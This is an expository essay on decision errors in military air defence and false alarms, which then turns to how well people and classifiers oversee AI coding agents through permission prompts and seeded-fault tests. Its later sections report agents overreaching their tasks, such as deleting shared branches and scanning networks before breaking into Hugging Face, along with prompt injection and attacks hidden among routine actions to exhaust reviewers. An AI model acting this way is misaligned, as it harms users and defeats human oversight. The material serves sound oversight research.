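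The Vincennes crew had many reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired back. New rules then reminded captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. In signal detection terms, the Navy had made a miss seem worse and so lowered the threshold for firing. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) treats the Stark and the Vincennes as examples of two different ways such decisions can go wrong.

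The blog post *"Expectancy bias" in the USS Vincennes shootdown* (2007) summarises the psychologist Gary Klein's objection that expectation "explains too much". Of the 150 aircraft that US ships in the Gulf challenged in the month before the shootdown, 83% were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. If Rogers, the ship's captain, had held fire and an F-14 had then hit his ship, critics could have blamed expectation for that too.

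Klein is right that the label is too easy to apply after the event, but his figures give less support to the decision to fire. They cover only aircraft that had already made a ship suspicious, while in one week that July at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through a single control centre in the region. Military aircraft also do not always attack, and Iran's air force had made no confirmed attack on shipping since February. A challenged aircraft was probably military, but leaving the gunfight aside, Rogers had little reason to think it would attack.

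Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, reports that five people at five consoles remembered the aircraft descending. According to Rogers's memoir, the Navy's medical team thought it "highly implausible" that so many experienced people would all distort the data in the same way. But the five may not have judged independently, because they shared voice circuits and one of them was repeatedly calling out updates. Some memories may also have formed later. Fogarty noticed that one supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 ft, which was the airliner's height as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit.

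The crew may also have been reading data for the wrong aircraft. The airliner's track number changed early in the flight, and Roberts describes one later reconstruction in which some operators called up data for a US Navy jet that was descending elsewhere. Fogarty's timeline partly supports this. At 06:52 an operator selected the airliner's old number for five seconds and got data for an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, when its real speed was about 380. But Fogarty ruled out one kind of mix-up, in which two aircraft share a number on the data link between ships.

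Klein himself attributes the mistake to the display. The large screens the captain watched did not show altitude. A small readout did, but it gave no trend, so an operator had to remember the previous number to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty also suggested that someone could have read out the distance, which was falling, and listeners could have mistaken it for the altitude. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns partly to flaws in military software development.

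These explanations can all be partly true. The altitude error is the hardest part to explain, but it may have mattered less than the F-14 label, because the ship announced its intention to fire three minutes before launch, when the crew was still passing correct altitudes to the captain. Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. In his endorsement of Fogarty's report, General Crist thought the crew's report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal", while Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive.

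The Navy was also investigating itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its corridor. Roberts adds that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters at the time.

Roberts warns that the Vincennes case came to be used as evidence for a theory about stress that had begun as a guess about the same case. Fogarty said that stress "may have played" a major role. Psychologists who had read his report then told Congress that it clearly had, and Congress paid for a research programme on decisions under stress. Studies from that programme cited the Vincennes as an example of the problem.

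The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, tracked the same aircraft, and two of them identified it as a regular passenger flight. Their captain judged it no threat, partly because of how such flights had behaved before. He had received many of the same warnings about Iran, so the warnings alone do not explain the mistake. But the airliner was not flying towards his ship, and his ship was not in a gunfight.

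### What the exercises had shown

The Vincennes had the Navy's highest rating for training and readiness when it left for the Gulf. Its crew had practised against simulated missiles, small boats and terrorist aircraft. In exercises like these, an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship is often an enemy, which may have taught the crew to expect an enemy. The crew did have some practice at picking out attackers among normal air traffic, from an exercise in the Philippines two months earlier. But they missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because the Navy cut their preparation short.

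Fogarty evidently thought that missile exercises didn't test whether crews would shoot too readily. He recommended that some of the drones fly like airliners and send civilian codes while close to simulated enemies.

No one has shown that exercises caused the crew's expectations, and intelligence reports and earlier clashes with Iran could also have produced them. Rogers has cited his team's skill in training as a reason to doubt that they panicked. Crist thought the ship's drills could not have warned Rogers about a weakness in his team. For the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and an inexperienced officer had taken over coordinating the ship's air defence. This removed a check on the reports reaching Rogers, but the weakness became obvious only in combat.

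Exercises were a better guide to the Patriot accidents. IFF performed very badly in Iraq, which the Defense Science Board called "not exactly a surprise" because many training exercises had shown the same fault. The Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley says operational tests between the two Gulf wars also produced some of the same kinds of incident. Drills can reveal dangerous weaknesses if they allow events to go wrong, but someone still has to act on the results.

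No public study appears to compare the same air-defence crews' performance in exercises and in operations. Armed forces record many exercises, and the Aegis combat system recorded real engagements in detail, so a comparison may be possible with classified data. Until somebody publishes one, there is no way to tell whether crews fire wrongly more often in combat than in training, or by how much.

### Mistaking a drill for an attack, or an attack for a drill

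All of this assumes that crews know whether they are in an exercise. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks on the United States and Canada, showed a full-scale Soviet nuclear strike. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators had seen false warnings before, but this one had all the signs of a real attack.

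UPI (2019) reports that an officer mistakenly put a war-games tape into the live warning system, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* says the apparent cause was routine testing of an overworked computer. Either way, the system displayed simulated missiles as real ones. Staff found the error by checking other sources, which showed no attack. An operator could not have found it by studying the screen more carefully, because the simulation was realistic, as a good drill should be. NORAD later moved such testing to a separate site.

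The opposite doubt arose on 11 September 2001. NORAD was running a large exercise when a civilian air traffic controller telephoned its north-eastern sector to report a hijacking, and the person who answered asked whether this was "real-world or exercise". According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), NORAD's commander estimated it took about 30 seconds to adjust to the real situation. The Commission judged that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff were on duty than usual.

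On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. He played a recorded message that began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the sentence "This is not a drill." An officer on duty later said he had heard only that sentence. The officer sent a real alert to phones across the state, telling people to take shelter from an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

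The officer's colleagues had heard the same recording and understood that it was a drill. State investigators reported that he had confused drills with real events before, so his mistake is weak evidence of how often a typical officer would make it. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American communications, also criticised the software. The prompt asking him to confirm that he was sure used the same wording for tests and real alerts, and he clicked "yes".

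## People who approve the actions of AI coding agents

A programmer who works with an AI coding agent may have to answer dozens of prompts a day, whereas the officer in Hawaii clicked "yes" once. Nearly all of the programmer's prompts concern something harmless.

### What a coding agent asks permission to do

A coding agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next one. The agent can read and edit files, fetch web pages and run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. A shell command might run a harmless test, but it might also erase a database or upload a password.

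A permission prompt shows the programmer a command the agent proposes to run, and the programmer allows or refuses it. As in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system acts only with a person's approval.

Much of the evidence concerns Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file, and users who tired of this could turn the prompts off entirely. Auto mode is a compromise in which an AI classifier decides whether to approve actions instead of the user. The agent can read files and make edits within the project without a check. The classifier checks all other actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might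 lead it to approve something it should block.

Some dangerous actions come from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Others happen because the agent misunderstands its task or does more than the user wanted. In one case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on a project. The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, though the user may have meant only those on her own machine. To catch this, an overseer has to read the command carefully and compare it with what she asked for.

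### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor hired for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own code. They knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour.

Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ever ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). They blocked it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

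Anthropic gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The share it blocked did not change with session length.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a difference between groups of testers. Someone who clicks without reading will reach 50 prompts sooner than someone who studies each one, so the late group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose when to make the swap, information that would help show how much this matters.

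### How much the person added

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%). The classifier alone would have stopped 89.0%.

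The main reason for this tiny gain is that the testers caught so little. Even if their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the combined hit rate would have been only

1 − (1 − 0.890) × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 90.5%

The testers' mistakes overlapped with the classifier's. Testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5.2% of those that it missed, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognize as harmful. The testers therefore did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, where human review is most valuable.

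This calculation assumes that adding a classifier wouldn't change how people behave. They might check even less if they knew about it, or they might check more if it handled the routine commands and left them only a few to judge.

Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment. That is a serious omission, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%. In an earlier article, Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 from its employees' work, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. The classifier has changed since, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, but the earlier results make it unlikely that its 89% score in this experiment came from blocking indiscriminately.

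No similar check exists for the testers. If they refused harmless commands about 3% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's real users refuse prompts in general, their *d′* would be roughly 0.8, compared with about 1.4 for the Boston radiologists in the clinic. The 3% is a guess based on different people doing different work, but the resulting estimate suggests that the testers barely distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones.

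### Were the testers more careful than real users, or less?

Several features of the study should have made the testers more careful. They knew they were being evaluated, which can cause hypervigilance. The command was clearly dangerous, while a dangerous command in real work may look like sensible problem-solving. Even one bad command in 50 or 100 prompts is probably a far higher rate than most programmers encounter, and people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. The testers also had only one session to form the habit of clicking "approve", while regular users have months.

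Other features should have made them less careful. The code was not theirs, and they could reasonably assume that an environment built for a study held nothing worth protecting. They also knew the project less well than its owner would, which makes it harder to tell whether a command fits the task. Their experience is unclear, because Anthropic's text describes them as professional testers, but a chart caption quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes them as developers.

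There is some evidence that stakes affect how carefully people use these tools. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission prompts, and 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. If the same people are even less careful in an experiment, it will overstate how many dangerous commands they would approve at work.

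Cavalier behaviour does not easily explain the decline during the session, because the stakes were equally low from start to finish. But it could have lowered the hit rate throughout. The figure for programmers working on their own code might be well above 13.6%, or below it.

### When people know that some commands are dangerous

People do much better when they are looking for threats. Wauters made a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands under time pressure, knowing that some are attacks. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. About 34% of the commands were threats. The average player missed a third of the threats, but only 11.7% of the obviously destructive ones, such as a command to delete every file on the computer.

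Most players of a security game recognised obvious threats when they were looking for them, but Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of commands that were also supposed to be clearly dangerous. Ignorance was therefore probably not the main reason for the testers' misses. The contrast resembles the one between announced and unannounced stalls in a flight simulator, but it is much less controlled, because the players had chosen to play, some may have played repeatedly, and the commands were different.

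The players' scores would still be a poor forecast of live supervision. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The others who caught every threat did so partly by blocking many more safe commands, which would soon become intolerable in a real job.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise the same simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

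A miss is harder to define here than in Anthropic's experiment. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they hadn't requested but many people would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling, so some of the "misses" must have been deliberate.

Another group first set standing rules for whether the agent should be allowed to take four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things, forbidden to take them, or required to ask first. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve everything. Seeing fewer prompts, about 11 instead of 18, did not make them more careful. Writing the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this. Yan also added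 people to this group after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed slightly from the start.

### Approval rates in live use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission prompts; its earlier article put the figure at 93%. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Anthropic takes the high approval rate for individual commands as a sign that many users approve them by reflex.

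That may be true, but the approval rate can't establish it. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3% of harmless commands because they would prefer a different approach. If they catch every dangerous command, their intervention rate is

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.03 ≈ 3.1%

If they catch none, it is 3.0%. A perfect overseer and a useless one would both approve about 97% of prompts.

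The rejected plans aren't conclusive evidence either. Users have far more to object to in a plan than in a command, because a plan can be too complicated or solve the wrong problem without being dangerous. They often reject a plan just to ask for changes. A user who has already corrected the plan also has some reason to expect the commands that follow to be acceptable.

Experienced developers do much of their oversight outside approval prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 of them and found that they also set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it as it goes and review the result. A developer who approves a file change in two seconds may intend to read it properly later. This is reasonable if she can undo the change, but a later review can't undo a command that has already sent a password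 to someone else.

Many users have also stopped seeing some of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point bypassed prompts or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. The 97% covers only the prompts that still appear, and the people who still see most prompts may be more cautious than average.

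### Harm in manual and automatic sessions

Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and judged how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automatic ones.

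These percentages have the same weakness as the Autopilot crash files. They are shares of flagged sessions and don't show how many dangerous commands anyone caught. Suppose both modes had the same number of sessions, and 24 sessions in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 381 manual sessions and 1,000 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although both modes were equally harmful. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems also flagged sessions for attempts that the classifier had blocked.

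The users may also have differed, because auto mode was optional at the time. Programmers who work on live company systems may have kept the manual prompts because mistakes there can do serious damage. The manual group would then have had more opportunities for serious harm.

Users' experience could also have affected the comparison between the two modes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users did so more as they gained experience. If experienced users also preferred auto mode here, they may have made it look better than it is by giving clearer instructions and having fewer accidents, or worse by setting the agent longer and riskier tasks. Assigning users to the two modes at random would have removed this problem.

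Anthropic used these results to justify making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later release extended this to every plan. The company had a commercial interest in the outcome. It says that auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption and that business customers who adopted it propose about 25% more code changes.

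The classifier did far better than inattentive testers, but nobody has compared it with a programmer who reads every command on a system she knows, so the evidence doesn't show that machines oversee agents better than people in general. Anthropic wrote in its earlier article that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a programmer, and in its August announcement it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

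### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for the loss of attention that comes with repeated permission prompts. Salerno and colleagues surveyed programmers, and a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of using an agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the user of an agent is trying to finish her own work while she is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe. Unlike a baggage screener, who only has to judge, the programmer has to divide her attention, which makes automation complacency more likely.

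Some of this apparent fatigue may be learned trust. Under the rule that described a driver's growing trust in her car, the estimated chance that the next prompt is dangerous falls from 14% after five harmless prompts to about 2% after 50. A tester who pays less attention by then may have learned that the agent is usually safe, without being tired at all. The difference matters in practice because rest would not reduce that trust, though it should cure tiredness.

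Either way, extra prompts have a drawback. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a person about more actions can make an agent less safe, because each request uses up some of her attention. The rates in Anthropic's experiment show how this could happen. If an agent attempts ten dangerous commands, a selective system might show the overseer eight of them, all early in a session. At a hit rate of 17%, she would stop 1.4 on average. A more cautious system might show her all ten, but only after 50 other prompts, when her hit rate has fallen to 5%. She would then stop 0.5 on average. The example assumes that more prompts cause the whole decline in the hit rate, although part of it may reflect differences between the testers.

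### Checking the work without finding the fault

An overseer may also be alert and busy but still ineffective. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three easily confused kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how careful and successful people think they have been. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do to check the agent's work. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault.

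The 36 participants each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a fault that made the automatic tests fail, and one with a silent fault that the tests missed. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. After the first round, they saw how their solutions had done. The researchers recorded what participants typed and where they looked, and asked how confident they were.

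Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent faults with usable results. They rarely knew when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault and gave a confidence rating, the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5.

Nor were they idle. The researchers traced how far each attempt at checking got.

| Stage reached on silent-fault tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
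| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the fault | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

In one task, for example, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not. In five cases across the tasks, participants produced evidence that exposed the fault but did not realize what it meant.

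Most of these people would have looked diligent in an activity log. Participants who fixed a silent fault spent more of their time not typing than those who missed it (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer, 10.8 minutes on average against 5.8. Eye movements did not reliably predict who would succeed.

Participants did better in the second round, as one would expect in a drill. They had just learned that some of their solutions were faulty, and one reported suspecting a trap and checking more thoroughly as a result. Participants checked as often as before but targeted their checks better. Some of the gain may have come from practice. The first round is probably the better guide to how people behave when they have no particular reason for suspicion.

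A visible failure seemed to help participants catch silent faults, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct solution came in between. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and in the pooled data from all tasks, silent faults were no easier to catch after a visible failure than before one.

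The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose, since success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which should have made participants more suspicious. But one participant said that the tasks felt low-stakes and that he or she would check more if the work were serious.

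### Professionals on their own projects

Studies of real work rely mostly on programmers' own reports. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, asking about seven types of action, from running destructive commands to opening files that contain passwords. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review.

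Developers who reviewed code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who said they thoroughly reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action with little scrutiny, compared with 67% of the others. Some harmful actions leave no trace in the code. For example, an agent can read a secret key and send it elsewhere while writing a flawless program. An employer who tested only code review could easily overrate an overseer who checks code thoroughly but not actions.

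Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents, which they did because they suspected that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported scrutinizing six of the seven types of action less than other developers did.

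That last result seems to conflict with the idea that real stakes make people careful. Developers on such projects may have other safeguards, or they may have answered more frankly. The answers to Salerno and colleagues' survey were more reassuring. Nearly half of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. About a fifth said they approved by default. Neither survey checked these answers against what people did, and people who approve requests out of habit may not remember doing so.

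Observation would be better evidence. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), participants supervised an agent on their own development tasks for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The code was therefore not meaningless to them, but explaining each step to a researcher may have changed how they worked. The study aimed to describe how they supervised, not to count the faults they caught. The largest gap in this evidence would be filled by an experiment that measured what share of faults professionals catch in their own projects when they aren't told when to expect one.

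Records of finished work are a partial substitute for data on live approvals, and they count against the idea that developers simply grow more complacent as they work with agents. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 shared code projects before and after agents began contributing. Their reviews of proposed changes became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers on projects with no agent activity, so something other than the agents was probably responsible. Developers who worked with agents also tested their code slightly more than before. However, these records cover only the review of finished code, not the commands that developers approved along the way.

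## Testing human oversight of AI agents before deployment

Developers rely heavily on people to catch AI agents' mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before intervention. Before releasing a new agent, a developer may therefore want to test the people who will approve its actions or check its work.

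Past research offers little guidance on testing human oversight before deployment. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that most of it is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks, and so is disconnected from practice. Developers also have to be careful about what they conclude when reviewers pass a test, because a pass can support three different claims.

| Claim | Test that supports it | What a pass leaves open |
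|---|---|---|
| She can recognise a fault when told to look for one | Announced exercise | Whether she looks when nobody tells her to |
| She notices a fault unprompted | Unannounced seeded event in ordinary work | Whether she would notice after a long quiet spell |
| She still notices faults after weeks of trouble-free work | Extended trial at realistic prevalence and workload | Whether she would notice kinds of fault that the trial left out |

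### Announced exercises

In an announced exercise, the reviewer goes through a set of proposed actions, knowing that some are harmful. The exercise is quick, because she can judge dozens of harmful actions in an afternoon. The set must also contain harmless actions, or someone who refuses everything will get a perfect score.

A drill is most useful for finding reviewers who aren't ready. A reviewer who is looking for dangerous commands and still approves one that erases a database needs more training before it makes sense to test her vigilance. If she passes, the developer learns only that any later misses are unlikely to happen because she doesn't know the kinds of faults used in the drill.

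Overseers' answers in a test can be difficult to mark because reviewers may disagree about which actions are safe. The simulation study *Oversight Has a Capacity* used a language model to imitate three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, who each labelled the same 125 agent actions. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one only 45. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less, but a test should not penalise a reviewer for a defensible judgement. The developer can write down in advance what the agent is allowed to do, or use only faults that nearly everyone would reject, although the second option makes the test easier than the job.

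### Seeded events in ordinary work

A developer who wants to learn whether a reviewer notices faults unprompted has to put a fault into her normal work without warning. Anthropic did this in a study environment with 1,053 testers by swapping the text of a permission prompt. The testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

The same approach could work on real projects. If the reviewer approves the false command, the software discards it and runs the original. If she rejects it, the software shows her a notice that this was a test, followed by the real request. For reviewers who check finished work, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor (a hidden way into the system). A safeguard must then keep that change out of the live product even if the reviewer approves it.

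The developer also has to define what counts as catching a fault. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected an agent scanning a network for ways in, but nobody stopped the evaluation, and agents from the same evaluations later broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, reconstructs this case and proposes that future tests measure, among other things, how often reviewers reject seeded unsafe requests, how long they take to decide, and how much time passes between an alert and an effective stop. Raftari would compare this stopping time with the shortest time in which an agent could do harm. By that standard, a reviewer who notices a fault but stops the agent too late has not caught it.

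### How many seeded events a test needs

Suppose a reviewer misses a share *m* of faults, and that each seeded event is independent of the others. Her chance of catching all *n* events is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

The smallest test that can show with 95% confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 5% of events has 59 events, and she must catch all of them. If her true miss rate were 5%, her chance of a perfect score would be 5.1% with 58 events and 4.8% with 59, and it has to be 5% or less.

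How long this takes depends on how rare the events are. The following figures assume one seeded event per 1,000 actions and 200 reviewed actions a day.

| Miss rate to rule out | Events needed, with no misses | Actions reviewed | Reviewer-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 14 | 14,000 | 70 |
| 10% or more | 29 | 29,000 | 145 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 59,000 | 295 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 299,000 | 1,495 |

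For one person, 295 days is more than a year of work. Ten reviewers could finish in about six weeks, but the result would describe the team's average performance. Each reviewer would encounter about six faults, and someone who misses 20% of faults has a 26% chance of catching all six.

Because the 59-event test allows no misses, a reviewer who misses only 1% of faults would still fail it 45% of the time. The developer can allow one miss by using 93 events, or two by using 124, but must choose the number of events beforehand. If retakes were allowed, a team that misses 5% of faults would have about a 39% chance of passing the 59-event test within ten attempts.

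Showing that oversight is bad takes much less testing than showing that it is good. Someone with a 5% miss rate would miss three or more of ten events only about 1% of the time, so three misses in ten are strong evidence of a higher rate. Reviewers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers would almost certainly miss at least that many. The test would take about 50 reviewer-days.

All of these figures assume independent events. Fifty-nine variations on the same deleted database are closer to one test than to 59, since a reviewer who recognises the first will probably recognise the rest. A rough correction from survey statistics divides the number of events by 1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*, where *k* is the number of events of each kind and *r* is the correlation between them. If the 59 events came from six kinds of fault, with a correlation of 0.2, they would count as about 21 independent events. A test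 with no misses would then rule out only miss rates above about 13%.

### The cost of seeding more often

A developer can shorten the test by planting faults more often. With one fault per 20 actions, the test would need only 1,180 actions, or six reviewer-days, but the fault rate would rise from 0.1% to 5%. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so the shorter test would probably overstate how well reviewers catch faults in live supervision.

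The signal detection model gives an idea of the size of this effect for an ideal reviewer who distinguishes harmful from harmless actions well (*d′* = 3) and treats a miss as 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Prevalence | Threshold | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2 | 3% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% |

This reviewer's true miss rate is below 5% in the short test, but she would miss nearly a third of the faults at the lower prevalence. Real reviewers don't follow the ideal rule exactly, so the numbers show only how large the error could be.

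One compromise is to test at several rates, such as one event in 50, in 200 and in 1,000, and look for a trend. In the airport security game, players' detection rate fell by roughly the same number of percentage points with each tenfold drop in frequency. If reviewers showed a similar pattern, the developer could extrapolate to rates too low to test directly. This would be weaker evidence than a direct test, but better than assuming the rate makes no difference.

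### Weeks without a fault

Even the 295-day trial does not show that reviewers stay alert through weeks of trouble-free work. At 200 actions a day, one event per 1,000 actions is one event a week. A reviewer who catches one learns that faults do occur and may look more carefully for some time afterwards.

To test the claim directly, the developer would have to give each reviewer a quiet period before each seeded event. If each quiet period lasted 20 working days, 59 events would take 1,180 reviewer-days and 236,000 actions. A company with 59 reviewers could finish in a month by giving each reviewer one event. Few companies would do this for every release, but a smaller trial may be enough to show whether detection falls sharply after a quiet month, even if it can't put a tight limit on the miss rate.

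Any real mistakes the agent makes during the trial would interrupt the quiet period. The developer would need to record those mistakes and when reviewers learned of them. Otherwise, the trial might include reviewers who were already on guard because of a mistake the day before.

### Workload limits and rotation

A test result applies only to a workload like the one in the test. A company that tests its reviewers at 200 actions a day and then asks for 400 no longer knows how well they perform. It may be tempted to raise the workload because slow reviewers hold up expensive agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that sessions with its model Claude are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for human input.

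*Oversight Has a Capacity* models how a reviewer could become less reliable as her workload grows. The simulated reviewer is perfect for a fixed number of actions, then her reliability falls by two percentage points with each further action until it reaches 20%. When she was perfect for the first 25 actions and had to check all 125, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That share fell to 42% when the software approved some actions itself and sent her only 64% of the total.

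An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, when the software sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attack hidden among 50 routine actions succeeded 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, attacks began to succeed only when hidden among roughly 100 routine actions.

These results depend on an assumed fatigue curve that nobody fitted to data from real people. The developer could collect that data by placing seeded events at random points in the working day and comparing detection rates with the number of actions each reviewer had already checked. If detection fell sharply after 80 actions, a quota of 200 would be too high.

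Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long-running tasks between several people, and rotation between tasks or between working with and without AI. They call planted errors "canaries" and suggest that missing one could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. A break is a minor interruption and a reasonable response to a single miss. Retraining or reassignment should require more evidence, since even a reviewer who catches 95% of canaries will sometimes miss one. Rotation has a drawback, because someone new to a project is less able to judge whether a command fits the task.

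A sudden surge of alerts needs its own test, because an extended trial at the usual pace would not show how reviewers cope when the queue grows tenfold and they start to hurry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail.

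### Correcting drill scores

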